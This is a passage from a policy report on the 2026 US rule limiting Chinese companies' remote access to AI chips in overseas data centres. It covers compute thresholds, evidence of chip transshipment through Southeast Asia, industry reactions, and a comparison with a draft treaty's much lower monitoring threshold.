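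Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the supplier files reports. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia without a license, but its suppliers need one if they know it will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

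In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) use trade statistics to argue that many restricted chips pass through Southeast Asia. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, would produce the same gap, so prices are better evidence. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far more typical of AI servers than of ordinary ones.

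According to the article, the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip used as much power as those in Colossus, that would be about a million H100s, about as many as IFP thinks Chinese companies can use remotely. A limit on rentals does not affect chips already smuggled into China.

### How companies and Washington reacted

Nvidia began limiting rentals to Chinese companies before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. If Nvidia counted that in chips, an operator with 100,000 H100s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times what BIS now allows without a license. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that after BIS released the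 rule, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

The rule quickly affected sales. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centers with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. Some of the halted shipments may resume once buyers have licenses, so that business may not all be lost.

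The way the government wrote the rule also drew criticism. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

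Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the government also issued the 132-page rule without asking for comments first. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, while the rule is in force. Morrison Foerster lists the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites among the main subjects companies should consider raising.

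Congress may go further and extend export controls to remote access itself. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to do this. The change could matter most inside the United States, where, as Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company can legally build a data center and use it from abroad. Because the chips never leave the country, BIS has no export to license.

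### A much lower line in proposed treaties

Some proposals for international agreements on AI also use TPP to add up different chips, but with a far lower limit. A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, defines H100-equivalents through TPP and would require monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. That limit is 253,184 TPP (16 × 15,824), about 1/47 of the BIS limit. Six first-generation Blackwells or four Blackwell Ultras would fall below the treaty's limit.

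The draft treaty's threshold is lower because the treaty has a different purpose. BIS wants to hold back companies from certain countries, so it counts only the computing that serves them, and an American company can use a million H100s without approaching the limit. The treaty is meant to stop everyone from secretly training powerful models, so it counts all the chips in a cluster, no matter who uses them. It would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need five years to perform that many operations, while 758 would need 39 days.

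A limit of 16 chips would be much harder to enforce, because 16 H100s fit in two servers, while inspectors can find a large data center by its buildings and power supply. Countries would need to know where individual chips were, and someone could still try to evade the limit by keeping many small groups of chips in different places.
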